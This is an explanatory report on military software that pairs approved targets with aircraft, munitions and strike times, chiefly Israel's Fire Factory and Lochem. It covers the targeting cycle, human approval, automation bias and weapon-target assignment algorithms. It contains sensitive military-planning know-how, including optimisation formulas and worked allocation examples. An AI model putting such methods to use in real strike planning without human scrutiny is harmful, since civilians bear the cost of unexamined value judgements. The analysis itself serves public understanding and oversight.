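# AI systems that allocate munitions and prioritise targets for human approval: Fire Factory and similar tools

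## Where allocation tools sit between analysis and the order to strike

Fire Factory is software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use to plan air raids. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023), it takes data on targets the military has already approved, calculates munition loads, ranks the targets, assigns thousands of them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An IDF official said people vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans.

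Allocation tools such as Fire Factory match approved targets to aircraft, munitions and times, and produce a proposed strike plan. They are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend and leave the act to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Allocation tools do not need machine learning either, though newer ones may include it.

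### One target through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the repeated process in which armed forces set aims, find targets, plan and carry out strikes, and assess the results. Militaries divide it differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: overall goals, target identification, mission execution and assessment. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (November 2021 edition) has six phases. In practice the phases overlap and later ones can lead back to earlier ones, but an invented example with one target can show the order of the decisions. Suppose an air force wants to stop rocket fire from across a border, and the enemy stores some of the rockets in a warehouse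 at the edge of a town.

The cycle starts when a commander sets the aim, ordering the air force to cut the rocket fire within three days and to prioritise launchers, then stores. NATO's governing council approves the broad sets of targets, and the commander works within them. Software contributes little at this point. Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI support for high-level aims is still more aspiration than reality, although wargaming software may affect those aims indirectly.

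Intelligence staff then look for the rockets. Satellite images show lorries backing up to the warehouse at night, and an intercepted call mentions a delivery. Software can sift the images, connect them with the call and flag the building. Some tools also recommend it for attack. Analysts decide whether the warehouse becomes a candidate target. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* (March 2026), the intelligence directorate at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools and hospitals.

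The next step is target approval, in which a human decides whether forces may attack a particular person or object. In NATO, a Target Validation Board makes this decision. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board checks the warehouse against the commander's aims, the rules of engagement and international law, and assesses how credible the sources are. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, NATO's equivalent of the Israeli military's "target bank". Software can assemble the file for the board.

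Even after a target is approved, NATO requires a further legal assessment before any engagement, and warns that the word "target" does not make an attack lawful. An approval can also become outdated. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in. An allocation tool relies on the existing approval, so if a family moves into the office of a warehouse approved as a rocket store, the tool will keep treating the building as a rocket store until somebody corrects the record.

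The allocation tool starts with the choice of munition and aircraft. The warehouse is now one of 60 approved targets, and the air force has aircraft for 45 of them tonight. A weaponeer, the specialist who matches munitions to targets, would normally start from the building. Software has long helped with that part by estimating the probability of destroying a target of a given construction and simulating blast, heat and fragmentation to estimate the harm to civilians. Suppose one large bomb would flatten the warehouse but throw fragments into a block of flats 70 metres away, while two small guided bombs would probably destroy it and spare the flats. Only two aircraft carry the small bombs tonight, and several other targets also stand close to homes, so the best bomb for the warehouse depends on what every other target gets. Staff can work that out by hand for five targets, but there are far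 too many combinations for 60, let alone thousands.

The same calculation sets the strike times. The tool schedules the strike on the warehouse for 02:40. A bakery next door starts its shift at 04:00, which affects the plan only if someone has entered the bakery in the data and told the tool to avoid it. Fifteen approved targets get no aircraft and wait for another night because they ranked too low or suited the remaining aircraft badly, not because an officer rejected them.

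Plan approval is the human decision to accept a proposed plan, which sets out who strikes each target, with which weapon and when. An operations officer or commander may accept the plan, reject it or change it, for instance by reassigning the small bombs from one target to another. Software can display the plan, check it for clashes and show the drawbacks of a change. In NATO, the commander gives final approval to the prioritised list of targets, and staff brief individual weapon choices "if required", especially when they cannot reduce the expected harm to civilians. With 45 strikes on the list, the commander may look closely at a handful and accept the rest on trust.

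Strike authorisation is the order to carry out a particular attack. NATO calls the power to give this order target engagement authority. A commander holds this authority and may delegate it, depending on the target, the risk and the likely harm to civilians. The air headquarters then issues an air tasking order, which software can help to draft. Central Command typically plans these orders two days ahead. The people carrying out the attack should still cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be a military objective, or if the civilian harm would be excessive.

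After a strike, analysts assess the damage. Software can compare images from before and after and recommend a second strike, and the commander decides whether to order one. If half of a warehouse's roof is still standing and the lorries come back, the warehouse returns to the target list and goes through the allocation tool again the next day.

The tool works between two human decisions. People first approve the targets that may enter the plan, then approve or reject the plan the tool produces. The tool cannot add a building to the target bank or send an aircraft.

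In real organisations, these decisions are closer together than in the example. NATO's approved priority list is also a formal order to subordinate commands to engage the targets on it, so approving the plan and authorising the strikes are almost a single act. Colonel Rotem Beshi, commander of the Israeli military data unit Matzpen, told The Jerusalem Post that in the 2026 war with Iran, intelligence found a target, operational processes followed, and then came "concrete planning, approval, and the actual attack". His account includes only one approval between planning and attack. The steps are also compressed when targets turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. NATO has a separate procedure for these, called dynamic targeting, in which staff may have to finish developing, approving and ranking a target while they divert aircraft to it.

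NATO doctrine divides the work that Fire Factory does into three phases, handled by several staffs in turn: capabilities analysis, the assignment of forces, and mission planning. A single program that does all of it saves hours, but it also removes some of the hand-overs at which an officer might have questioned the choice of bomb for a target.

### Nominating tools, allocation tools and autonomous weapons

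Public debate often conflates nominating tools, allocation tools and autonomous weapons. A nominating tool recommends people or objects for attack. Wood and colleagues give two Israeli examples: Lavender, which scores individuals on data such as phone contacts and changes of address, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures. Legal definitions of an autonomous weapon vary, but their core is that, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

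| | Nominating tool | Allocation tool | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Surveillance and intelligence data | Approved targets, available aircraft and munitions | A target profile set in advance, and live sensor data |
| Output | Candidate targets | A plan that pairs targets with weapons and times | An attack |
| Next human decision | Target approval | Plan approval | None before the attack |
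| Typical error | A civilian or a home on the list | An approved target with the wrong bomb, hour or rank | An attack on the wrong thing |

Blanchard and Bruun's four-phase comparison places autonomous weapons only in the third phase, mission execution, whereas decision-support systems can appear in all four. Tools that nominate targets belong to the second phase, target identification. Allocation tools belong to both the second and third, because Blanchard and Bruun place choosing the most suitable means of attack in target identification, and "resource optimization", such as showing which weapons are available, in mission execution.

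Blanchard and Bruun also distinguish between direct and indirect risks of harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a threat poses a direct risk because it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system poses an indirect risk because someone must first believe the output and act on it. They conclude that safeguards for decision support have to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

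These distinctions matter because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another, which is the main argument of Wood and colleagues. The objection that Lavender may mistake a civilian for a fighter does not apply to software that never handles the evidence about who is a fighter. A different objection applies to allocation tools, which may trade one target off against another without anyone examining the choice. These tools are also hard to place in the scheme that Wood and colleagues propose, which treats target recommendation as decision support and puts logistics, maintenance and refuelling route planning under "process optimization". Fire Factory's work closely resembles logistics, but it allocates bombs to targets.

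Whether a system counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon depends on its configuration, its rules of engagement and the command over it, as well as on its design. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the Patriot detects and selects a target, and a human operator decides whether to fire. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages the target by itself, using the same launcher, radar and missiles. Blanchard and Bruun recommend asking whether the software is connected to a weapon and who must authorise what.

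An allocation tool could also cross the line from analysis to ordering strikes, without any change to its optimiser. This would happen if the air force in the example let its software send tasking orders straight to armed drones whenever no officer objected within five minutes. People would still have approved all 60 targets one by one, but nobody would have had to choose which 45 to strike tonight, at what hour or with which bomb.

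Some current products also combine nomination and allocation, so "allocation tool" is best understood as the name of a function that may be one part of a larger product. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, generates targets, identifies the weapon best placed to strike each one and assesses the damage afterwards. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that users could go from identifying a target to a course of action to "actioning that target, all from one system". The Economist found that people in the American and Israeli forces still approve each target, except in extreme circumstances such as air defence against many incoming missiles. People still make both decisions, but they may make them at the same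 screen within minutes of each other.

### Formal separation and practical influence

When Fire Factory became widely known in July 2023, Israeli officials told The Jerusalem Post that humans still make the decisions and that the technology reduces mistakes. A colonel in the IDF's information technology division, named only as Uri, said that work that used to take hours now took minutes, plus "a few more minutes for human review".

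Critics worry about automation bias in those few minutes. This is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt. Ingvild Bode, whom Blanchard and Bruun quote, describes it as placing more trust in automated outputs than in one's own "critical deliberative skills".

In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional interactive story Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, an analyst has three minutes to check the evidence that a man belongs to an enemy force. The analyst looks at only part of it and confirms the computer's score. The story illustrates how this could happen but is not evidence of how often it does. Blanchard and Bruun fear that speed and automation bias together could turn decision-support systems into "de facto" autonomous weapons, with an operator who passively approves their recommendations.

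A plan for 45 strikes poses a somewhat different problem from a file on one man, because each line may look reasonable, and a reviewer who suspects that a better plan exists would have to redo the calculation to find it. This difficulty can arise without any bias. Wood and colleagues point out that the way a system presents its recommendations can sway people even when they make the entire decision themselves. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) challenges the common assumption that these tools augment human decisions without influencing them. Beshi's own account of the Iran war supports this challenge to some degree, since Beshi said that Matzpen's applications "helped decide priorities".

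The question is whether a tool that cannot order a strike still shapes which strikes happen, and if so, how far human approval limits that influence. The public record on Fire Factory and its successor provides evidence about what the tools do and how the military uses them. The mathematics of allocation helps show where value judgements enter the plan, such as weighing the worth of a launcher against the risk to a block of flats. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over what counts as control of a decision and what a commander must personally check. Experimenters have measured how often people accept bad advice from machines, sometimes by planting mistakes that a careful reviewer ought to catch, known as seeded errors. Reporters have interviewed people who approved strikes in actual wars, and investigators have reconstructed strikes that went wrong.

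## What is publicly known about Fire Factory and its successor

Most of the public record on Fire Factory traces back to one Bloomberg article, published on 16 July 2023. This report calls Lochem, another Israeli system, its successor only because it is newer and does the same kind of job. The officer whose unit runs Lochem gave two fairly detailed interviews in 2026, but neither links the two systems.

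### The Bloomberg account

According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), Israeli officials described one system that selects targets for air strikes from large amounts of data and another, Fire Factory, that then assembles the raid from approved targets. The article gave few details of Fire Factory's four functions.

Bloomberg reported that Fire Factory calculates munition loads. This could mean that it chooses the bombs, or that it adds up what each aircraft has to carry after a weaponeer has chosen them. Adding up loads is close to bookkeeping, but choosing two small guided bombs over one large one for the warehouse next to the block of flats would affect how many people in the flats may die.

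Fire Factory also prioritises targets. Officers might enter a rank for each target for the software to sort, or the software might calculate the ranks from other data. In the second case, its formula helps determine which targets are postponed to another night.

The tool then assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and finally proposes a schedule. It is unclear whether "thousands" refers to a single plan or a whole campaign. The official's statement about human approval, which The Japan Times carried in full, covers Fire Factory and the target-selecting system together and does not show whether the same people review targets and plans.

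The only figures on time come from Colonel Uri, who said the process takes minutes instead of hours, plus a few more minutes for review. DailyAI's *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield* (2023), a long paraphrase of the Bloomberg article, quotes what he said next: "With the same amount of people, we do much more." He presented the saved time as a gain in output and did not mention using any of it for extra checks.

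If "a few minutes" means five, one officer reviewing a plan for 45 strikes would have less than seven seconds per strike, and with 1,000 strikes about a third of a second. Several officers could divide the work, and they would not have to approve the targets again. Uri did not specify the size of the plan. Neither DailyAI nor Inquirer Technology's *Israel uses AI to facilitate military operations* (2023), which also carries the quotation, makes clear whether he meant Fire Factory or the army's AI tools in general. If he meant Fire Factory, reviewers cannot be redoing the planning by hand, which used to take hours.

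### Conflicting versions of what the tool does

Other outlets changed details when they rewrote the Bloomberg article. DailyAI described Fire Factory as a system to "rank drone targets", apparently a garbled version of assigning targets to drones. Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report* changed the input from approved targets to "data from previous attacks". This makes Fire Factory sound like it learns from past raids, rather than planning new ones as Bloomberg described.

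Two later descriptions, both with contributions from Tal Mimran, an Israeli law scholar and former legal counsel for the army, link Fire Factory more closely to the choice of targets. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, write that it analyses data, including records of previously authorised targets, then calculates ammunition, proposes timelines, and ranks and allocates targets. They place it in two phases of the targeting cycle, target development and capabilities analysis. Staff build the case for attacking a building during target development, so a tool used in that phase could affect what enters the target bank.

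In *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications, Mimran described a chain in which a system called Alchemist collects information, Fire Factory sorts it into categories that may point to threats or targets, and Gospel turns the results into proposed targets.

Mimran may have inside knowledge, since he has taken part in deliberations over targets that a system had located. But his two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because it makes little sense to calculate ammunition before anyone has proposed a target. A single program could contain separate modules for sorting intelligence and planning raids, though neither account describes such a design.

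The version in which Fire Factory only plans attacks on approved targets has better support. Bloomberg got it from Israeli officials, and a study published a month earlier, *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023), contains a very similar description. It describes Israeli systems that can rank "hundreds and thousands of targets" and examine which armaments and people could act against them. Dolinko and Antebi judged that humans would take too long to do this or could not do it at all. They cited an earlier article on the military's AI, so their description did not come from Bloomberg. They did not name the system, but they covered this work under command and control and Gospel under intelligence, the same division Bloomberg reported.

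A more recent trade article, Autonomy Global's *New AI Division In IDF*, also describes Fire Factory as assigning aircraft to "pre-approved targets". This adds little independent evidence, because the wording is close to Bloomberg's and could easily come from it.

### Did Israel use Fire Factory in Gaza in 2021?

*The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) states that Fire Factory was first used in combat during operations against the Gaza Strip in 2021. Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites no source for the claim.

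The idea that Fire Factory was used in the 2021 Gaza conflict may have come from the Bloomberg article. According to DailyAI's paraphrase, the Israeli military called that 11-day conflict the world's first "AI war" because it had used AI to detect rocket launchpads and deploy drone swarms. Neither task is munitions allocation. Inquirer Technology, working from a Hindustan Times version of the story, put this passage straight after its description of Fire Factory and wrote that "the AI system" had identified the launchpads, so a reader would naturally assume it meant Fire Factory.

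Accounts from nearer the time point to other software. Frantzman (2021), writing two months after the conflict, quotes a speaker who said that finding targets now took several hours instead of days. Dolinko and Antebi link three intelligence tools to the operation: Alchemist, Gospel and a classified project called Depth of Wisdom. Their closest reference to strike planning is to a military intelligence unit that used AI to make maps for "accurate fire plans". Mimran and Dahan date Alchemist and Gospel to 2021 but give no date for Fire Factory.

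The military could have used an early version without naming it, but the evidence for this is weak. The evidence for use in the war that began in October 2023 is also weak. Autonomy Global reports that the military has used tools like Fire Factory "in Gaza and other theaters", but gives no date and names no official. Officials had refused to discuss specific operations with Bloomberg.

### Gaps in the record

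The Israeli military has not let outsiders examine its systems, and Sylvia concludes that nobody can determine their functions with any precision. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* made a similar point in 2024 about press reports on these tools, which outsiders cannot fully check. For Fire Factory, the missing facts include most of those needed to judge its influence:

- **The algorithm.** Fire Factory might search for the best plan mathematically, follow rules of thumb or use a trained model. It is also unknown what the tool tries to maximise, and whether expected civilian deaths lower a plan's score, rule it out above some limit or play no part.
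- **The options on the screen.** An officer who sees three plans with their drawbacks can make a real comparison. An officer who sees one plan can only accept it, reject it or look for changes unaided.
- **Rejections.** Officials say that people can turn a plan down, but they have not disclosed how often anyone does, or how often reviewers change individual strikes.
- **Errors.** For Lavender, reporters have at least published an alleged error rate of about 10%. There is no such figure for Fire Factory, nor any public definition of what would count as an error, such as a bomb larger than the target required.

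The military has also said much more about how people review targets than about how they review plans. Mimran and Dahan describe a "target room" where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise a suggested target and sometimes reject it. The military has said, either to them or publicly, that operational, legal and intelligence authorities separately examine each target Gospel suggests, and that Gospel gives the researcher understandable information about the basis for its suggestion.

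Little is publicly known about how strike plans are reviewed, beyond the official's statement to Bloomberg that people vet and approve them. The 2023 Ynetnews report adds that soldiers scrutinise the use of AI and can review how a system reached its conclusion, but this refers to military AI in general. It is unclear who reviews a plan, what they look at, and whether a lawyer sees the final pairing of bombs and targets.

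Mimran told AFCEA that operators come to rely too much on a system when they must either follow it or explain why they did not. He was describing a risk, not quoting an Israeli regulation. If a headquarters did work this way, officers could accept a plan with one click but would have to justify changing it, which would give tired officers a reason to accept.

### Lochem and the wars with Iran

The fullest description of Lochem comes from Colonel Beshi, the commander of Matzpen, in the March 2026 Ynetnews interview *Seconds that save lives* (which spells the names "Loham" and "Bashi"). According to the interview, Lochem links the target bank to the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces. Commanders use it to plan waves of strikes involving hundreds of aircraft.

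Beshi called Lochem "the core system the Air Force relies on for strike planning". After years of development, it first became operational in Operation Rising Lion, Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. Beshi said it was less mature then than in the 2026 war. He also said that what planners draw up in the system becomes a strike mission that reaches the pilot. Another staff therefore doesn't have to turn the plan an officer approves into orders.

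Other Matzpen programs work alongside it. Gantt-IT manages timelines and helps keep aircraft from bombing places where Israeli troops are, and two units from attacking the same objective at once. Staff used to sort out such clashes by phone. Another program, Pkuda, helps draft orders and compares them with old ones. The Ynetnews interview that describes Gantt-IT's safeguards does not cover checks for civilians near a target, which may take place elsewhere in the process. However, the news agency JNS reports that in an Israeli war drill, an automated "fire cycle" chose who would fire and which weapon would do the least harm to nearby noncombatants.

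Beshi told The Jerusalem Post that Lochem handled all the planning for attacks on Iran. His remark that software "helped decide priorities" referred to Matzpen's applications and processes as a whole, so it does not show that Lochem itself ranked targets. The newspaper asked how the new system had affected priorities among 2,600 military-industrial targets and 2,200 targets connected with the regime's strength, and Beshi declined to give specifics. As a general example, he said the tools could influence an aircraft's path so that it concentrated on some targets more than others.

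"Helped decide" could mean that the software displayed fuel and weapons data while officers set the order, or that it produced a ranking that officers adjusted. Beshi had a reason to stress his unit's importance, but even the weaker meaning involves some influence, because officers choose among the options that look feasible from the data. Such influence is consistent with the military's position, reported by Ynetnews, that a human always makes the final decision and AI does not decide to open fire, since a person can still give every order to fire after software has helped settle which targets come first.

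Ynetnews puts the scale of the campaign at more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, or about one every 86 seconds, but does not separate Israeli from American strikes. In its article *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior official says that the military could not have achieved this pace and volume without automated tools, and that such missions would have been impossible even months earlier. In Calcalist's *From drones to warnings*, a senior official says that AI planning tools coordinate hundreds of operations at once and replace work that would have needed large teams. The same official stresses that the military does not let AI make autonomous decisions, particularly on matters of life and death.

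Together, these statements suggest a practical limit on a commander's authority to reject a plan. The commander can easily remove the warehouse from tonight's list. But rejecting the whole plan and starting again by hand would slow the war, because it would mean returning to methods that the military's own officials say could not have sustained the campaign.

However, reviewers may have had more than minutes. The Economist reported that Israeli planners brought a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, listing the munitions needed for each, to pre-war preparations with the Americans. Beshi also credited preparation for the rapid execution of "preplanned strike programs" in the opening days. Officers could have examined those plans for weeks. They would have had less time for later strikes, since Beshi also praised the system for "quickly changing plans" during the fighting.

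Neither of Beshi's interviews mentions Fire Factory, and the connections between the two systems are circumstantial. Both match targets to aircraft and munitions, and some of the same people have links to both. Analytics India Magazine identified Aviad Dagan as director of the military's Digital Transformation Administration, and by 2026 he headed the command that includes Matzpen. Beshi also said that integrated systems were reducing the need for "branch-specific local solutions", and Fire Factory may have been one of these.

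The dates suggest that Lochem is not simply Fire Factory under a new name. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the military could already assemble raids with Fire Factory, while Lochem first became operational in June 2025. Lochem may have replaced Fire Factory or absorbed its code, or the two may have run side by side.

### Fire Weaver's two operators

Fire Weaver connects sensors and weapons in a network, and its software assigns each target to a shooter during a battle. The Israeli arms company Rafael developed it with the defence ministry's research directorate and the ground forces. According to Mimran and Dahan, the software bases the choice on location, line of sight, effectiveness and available ammunition. If a drone spots a missile team behind a wall, for example, the software might assign the target to a tank with a clear view rather than a closer one whose view is blocked.

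Rafael has described the human checks in Fire Weaver more precisely than the military has described those in Fire Factory or Lochem. Cranny-Evans reports in *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system* that a battalion command post has to approve engagements, and that the sensor and weapon operators must both agree before anyone fires. A Rafael representative told an armoured vehicles conference that the sequence takes five seconds because nobody has to talk over the radio. It is unclear whether the five seconds include the command post's approval.

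Requiring two people to agree lets either of them stop the shot. If the drone operator sees a child walk into view, he or she can refuse even if the tank gunner sees nothing wrong. The second agreement adds much less if both people rely on the same image or the same wrong coordinates. Talking by radio is slow, but it lets the gunner ask what the drone operator can see.

The two operators also make a narrower decision than someone reviewing an air raid plan. They decide whether to fire at one target, which at least one of them may be watching live. Nothing in Rafael's description requires either of them to consider whether a different weapon would be safer for people nearby, so the software's choice of shooter could go unexamined even when both pay close attention. An air force planner usually has more than five seconds, but has to judge many pairings at once, for strikes that may be hours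 away.

### The limits of interviews and press reports

Official interviews are good evidence that a system exists, roughly what it does and what the formal rules are. Israeli officials gave several outlets much the same account of human approval in 2023 and 2026. They are unlikely to have invented the rule, and no account of Fire Factory or Lochem describes either system launching a strike without a person's order.

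Interviews are much weaker evidence of how people apply the rule. The officials were promoting their own systems, sometimes anonymously, and gave no figures that outsiders could check. Critics' evidence is limited too. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that a human signature reveals little when officers approve targets in seconds. But his argument is about tools that generate targets, and it does not show how long anyone spends on a Lochem plan.

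The number of articles about Fire Factory is also misleading, because five outlets repeating Bloomberg amount to one source. The software's logs would be better evidence if they record each plan as the tool first proposed it, how long an officer had it open and what the officer changed. Comparing those plans with the strikes the air force carried out would show how often people departed from the software's choices, but not whether they agreed with the rest or had not looked at them.

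## How an allocation algorithm turns value judgements into a plan

Fire Factory's method is not public, but its task is an old one in operations research, the mathematics of planning. Researchers call it the weapon-target assignment problem, and A. S. Manne published an early formulation in 1958. The published work shows what kinds of numbers someone has to enter before such a tool can produce a plan, though not the values Israeli officers use.

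### The formula

In the static version of the problem, all the strikes happen at once. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state it as choosing the assignments $x_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

- $i$ stands for a weapon, or one strike by one aircraft, and $j$ for a target.
- $x_{ij}$ is the decision. It is 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 if it does not, and each weapon can go to only one target.
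- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys target $j$, so $1 - p_{ij}$ is the probability that the target survives that weapon.
- $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, a number for how much its destruction matters.
- $\prod$ means multiplying over all weapons, and $\sum$ means adding over all targets.

Weapons sent elsewhere have an exponent of 0, so their factor is 1 and doesn't change the product. The product is the chance that a target survives everything sent against it, assuming that the strikes succeed or fail independently. Multiplying this chance by $V_j$ gives the value the enemy can expect to keep. The whole expression is the objective function, which the tool tries to minimise. Minimising the value that survives also maximises the value destroyed, because the two always add up to the same total.

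Engineers can estimate $p_{ij}$ from tests and past strikes, but someone has to set $V_j$ by judgement, because no test can establish that a rocket launcher is worth twice as much as a rocket store.

The product also makes the problem hard. Suppose a target is worth 10 and each strike has a 0.6 chance of destroying it. The first strike adds 6 to the expected value destroyed, but a second adds only 2.4, because it matters only if the first fails. So the software cannot score each pairing of weapon and target separately and add up the scores. If 45 different aircraft could each attack any of 60 targets, the number of possible assignments would have 81 digits. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which means in practice that no known method is fast on every large case.

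### Three targets and two strikes

This invented example uses no real weapon data and is small enough to solve by hand. An air force has approved three targets and can carry out two identical strikes tonight.

| Target | Value | Chance of success | Expected value destroyed by one strike | Expected civilian harm per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 3 |
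| C | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1 |

Six different plans use both strikes.

| Plan | Expected value destroyed | Expected civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10.2 | 4 |
| A and C | 10.0 | 2 |
| A twice | 8.4 | 2 |
| B and C | 8.2 | 4 |
| B twice | 5.5 | 6 |
| C twice | 4.8 | 2 |

Under the basic formula, which doesn't include harm, A and B score highest, at 10.2. A and C score 2% less but halve the expected harm, from 4 to 2. A and B would still score highest if the expected harm at B were 300.

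Civilian harm is easy to add to the formula. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) extends the problem to include the cost of the weapons. One of its methods subtracts that cost from the score, and civilian harm can be subtracted instead. If each unit of harm lowers the score by $\lambda$, the plan with A and B scores $10.2 - 4\lambda$ and the plan with A and C scores $10.0 - 2\lambda$. The two plans tie when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and above that the plan with A and C scores higher.

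Norkin's other method sets a limit on the total cost and solves the problem again for a series of limits. The results trace the Pareto frontier, the set of plans for which any improvement on one measure makes the other worse. The pair A and B and the pair A and C are both on this frontier. The first destroys slightly more, the second harms fewer people, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing between them.

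A commander who is shown only the top plan does not see this choice. The screen shows two approved targets with reasonable chances of success, and the plan contains no errors. The commander would discover the alternative only by asking about a target that is not in the plan.

### How software searches for a plan

Exact methods look for the plan with the best possible score, but for a long time they were too slow for real raids. In *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2004) solved cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. They noted in the journal version, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, that no earlier exact method could handle even 20 of each.

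Current methods are much faster. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, solved problems with 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop. Their software assigns weapons in packages, each a set of weapons for one target, such as two small guided bombs for a warehouse. It can calculate in advance how much of the target's value would survive each package. This removes the awkward product from the main problem, which is then to pick one package per target without using any weapon twice. There are too many packages to list, so the software starts with a few, looks for a missing one that would improve the total, adds it, and repeats until no addition helps. Further steps eliminate plans that assign half a bomb to each of two targets.

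Pytlak and colleagues tested this approach on an ordinary desktop computer. They solved a problem with 200 weapons and 200 targets in about a tenth of a second, and they say the problem takes tens of minutes in its original form. With 10,000 of each, it took about three minutes. Bloomberg Law reported that Fire Factory assigns thousands of targets, and an Israeli colonel said planning took minutes. Published methods could explain this performance without machine learning. But the test problems leave out fuel, routes and crew hours, and Pytlak and colleagues found it much harder to add constraints to the fastest method than to a slightly slower one.

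Greedy methods build a plan one strike at a time, always adding the strike that raises the score most. In the three-target example, a greedy method would pick A and then B, which is also the highest-scoring plan. Greedy methods can do badly when weapons differ. Suppose a warehouse and a bunker are each worth 10. A heavy bomb has a 0.9 chance of destroying the warehouse and a 0.8 chance of destroying the bunker, while a light bomb has a 0.8 chance against the warehouse and no chance against the bunker. The greedy method sends the heavy bomb to the warehouse because 9 is the largest gain, and the light bomb then adds only 0.8. Sending the heavy bomb to the bunker and the light one to the warehouse would have scored 16 instead of 9.8.

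*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the greedy approach as near-optimal in general, and adapts it for groups of armed platforms with poor communications. Each platform bids for targets according to how much its weapon would add, and the group settles conflicting bids by passing messages. No central computer works out the assignment, so someone would have to collect the whole plan in one place before a commander could review and approve it.

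Other methods start with many random plans, then combine and alter the better ones, so two runs on the same data may produce different plans. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) applies this idea to a version of the allocation problem with two aims, to leave few surviving targets and to use few weapons.

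Software can also learn to assign weapons by trial and error, instead of searching for a plan each time. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes software trained in a simulator where 50 drones attack three zones defended by four guns. Several times a second, the software chose a drone for each gun. Whenever a drone got through, the software lost points equal to the drone's explosive power times the value of the zone. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 22% lower than under a hand-written rule.

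Palmas set the values of the zones at 2, 5 and 10. The trained software developed what Palmas calls emergent behaviour, including treating some zones as "sacrificial" to protect more valuable ones. This behaviour came from the three values and the shortage of guns, not from a rule that anyone wrote. The trained software does not receive the zone values as an input, so an officer who disagreed with them could not simply change a setting and would probably need someone to retrain it.

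Language models appear to offer a way to allocate weapons without numerical weights. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the distances, speeds, threat levels and priorities in a simulated attack by ten missiles on three sites. The model took one to two seconds per answer. The ten interceptors it assigned stopped every missile, and conventional methods did about as well.

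The result comes from a single scenario and is hard to interpret because the program could take its first assignment from a conventional solver. The prompt told the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so if the run began with a solver's plan, the model may have succeeded mainly by leaving a good plan alone. Autenrieb and Ostermann stress that they set no weights in advance, but their prompt also told the model to prefer short distances and to prioritise important sites, whose priorities they had entered as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. These are value judgements too, and the prompt does not specify how to weigh distance against priority.

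Militaries are also exploring language models for broader planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several American programmes, including Thunderforge, which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building for wargaming and drafting courses of action. This task is less strictly defined than pairing bombs with targets, but a course of action can determine which targets matter before the pairing starts.

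### Strikes in several rounds

The dynamic version of the problem spreads the strikes over time, so that planners can see the results of one round before choosing the next. Researchers call this "shoot-look-shoot". In the three-target example, the air force could strike A first and check the result. If A is destroyed, the second strike goes to B; otherwise it goes to A again. Expected value destroyed rises from 10.2 to 10.9, and expected harm falls from 4 to 3.2 because the second strike sometimes goes to A instead of B. The drop in harm is a side effect, since the formula still doesn't include harm.

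Planning every possible sequence in advance quickly becomes impossible, so Pytlak and colleagues use software that plans all the remaining rounds, carries out only the first, checks which targets survived and then plans again. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, spreading the strikes over three rounds roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets compared with firing everything at once. About 40 targets survived either way, so the gain came from destroying higher-value ones.

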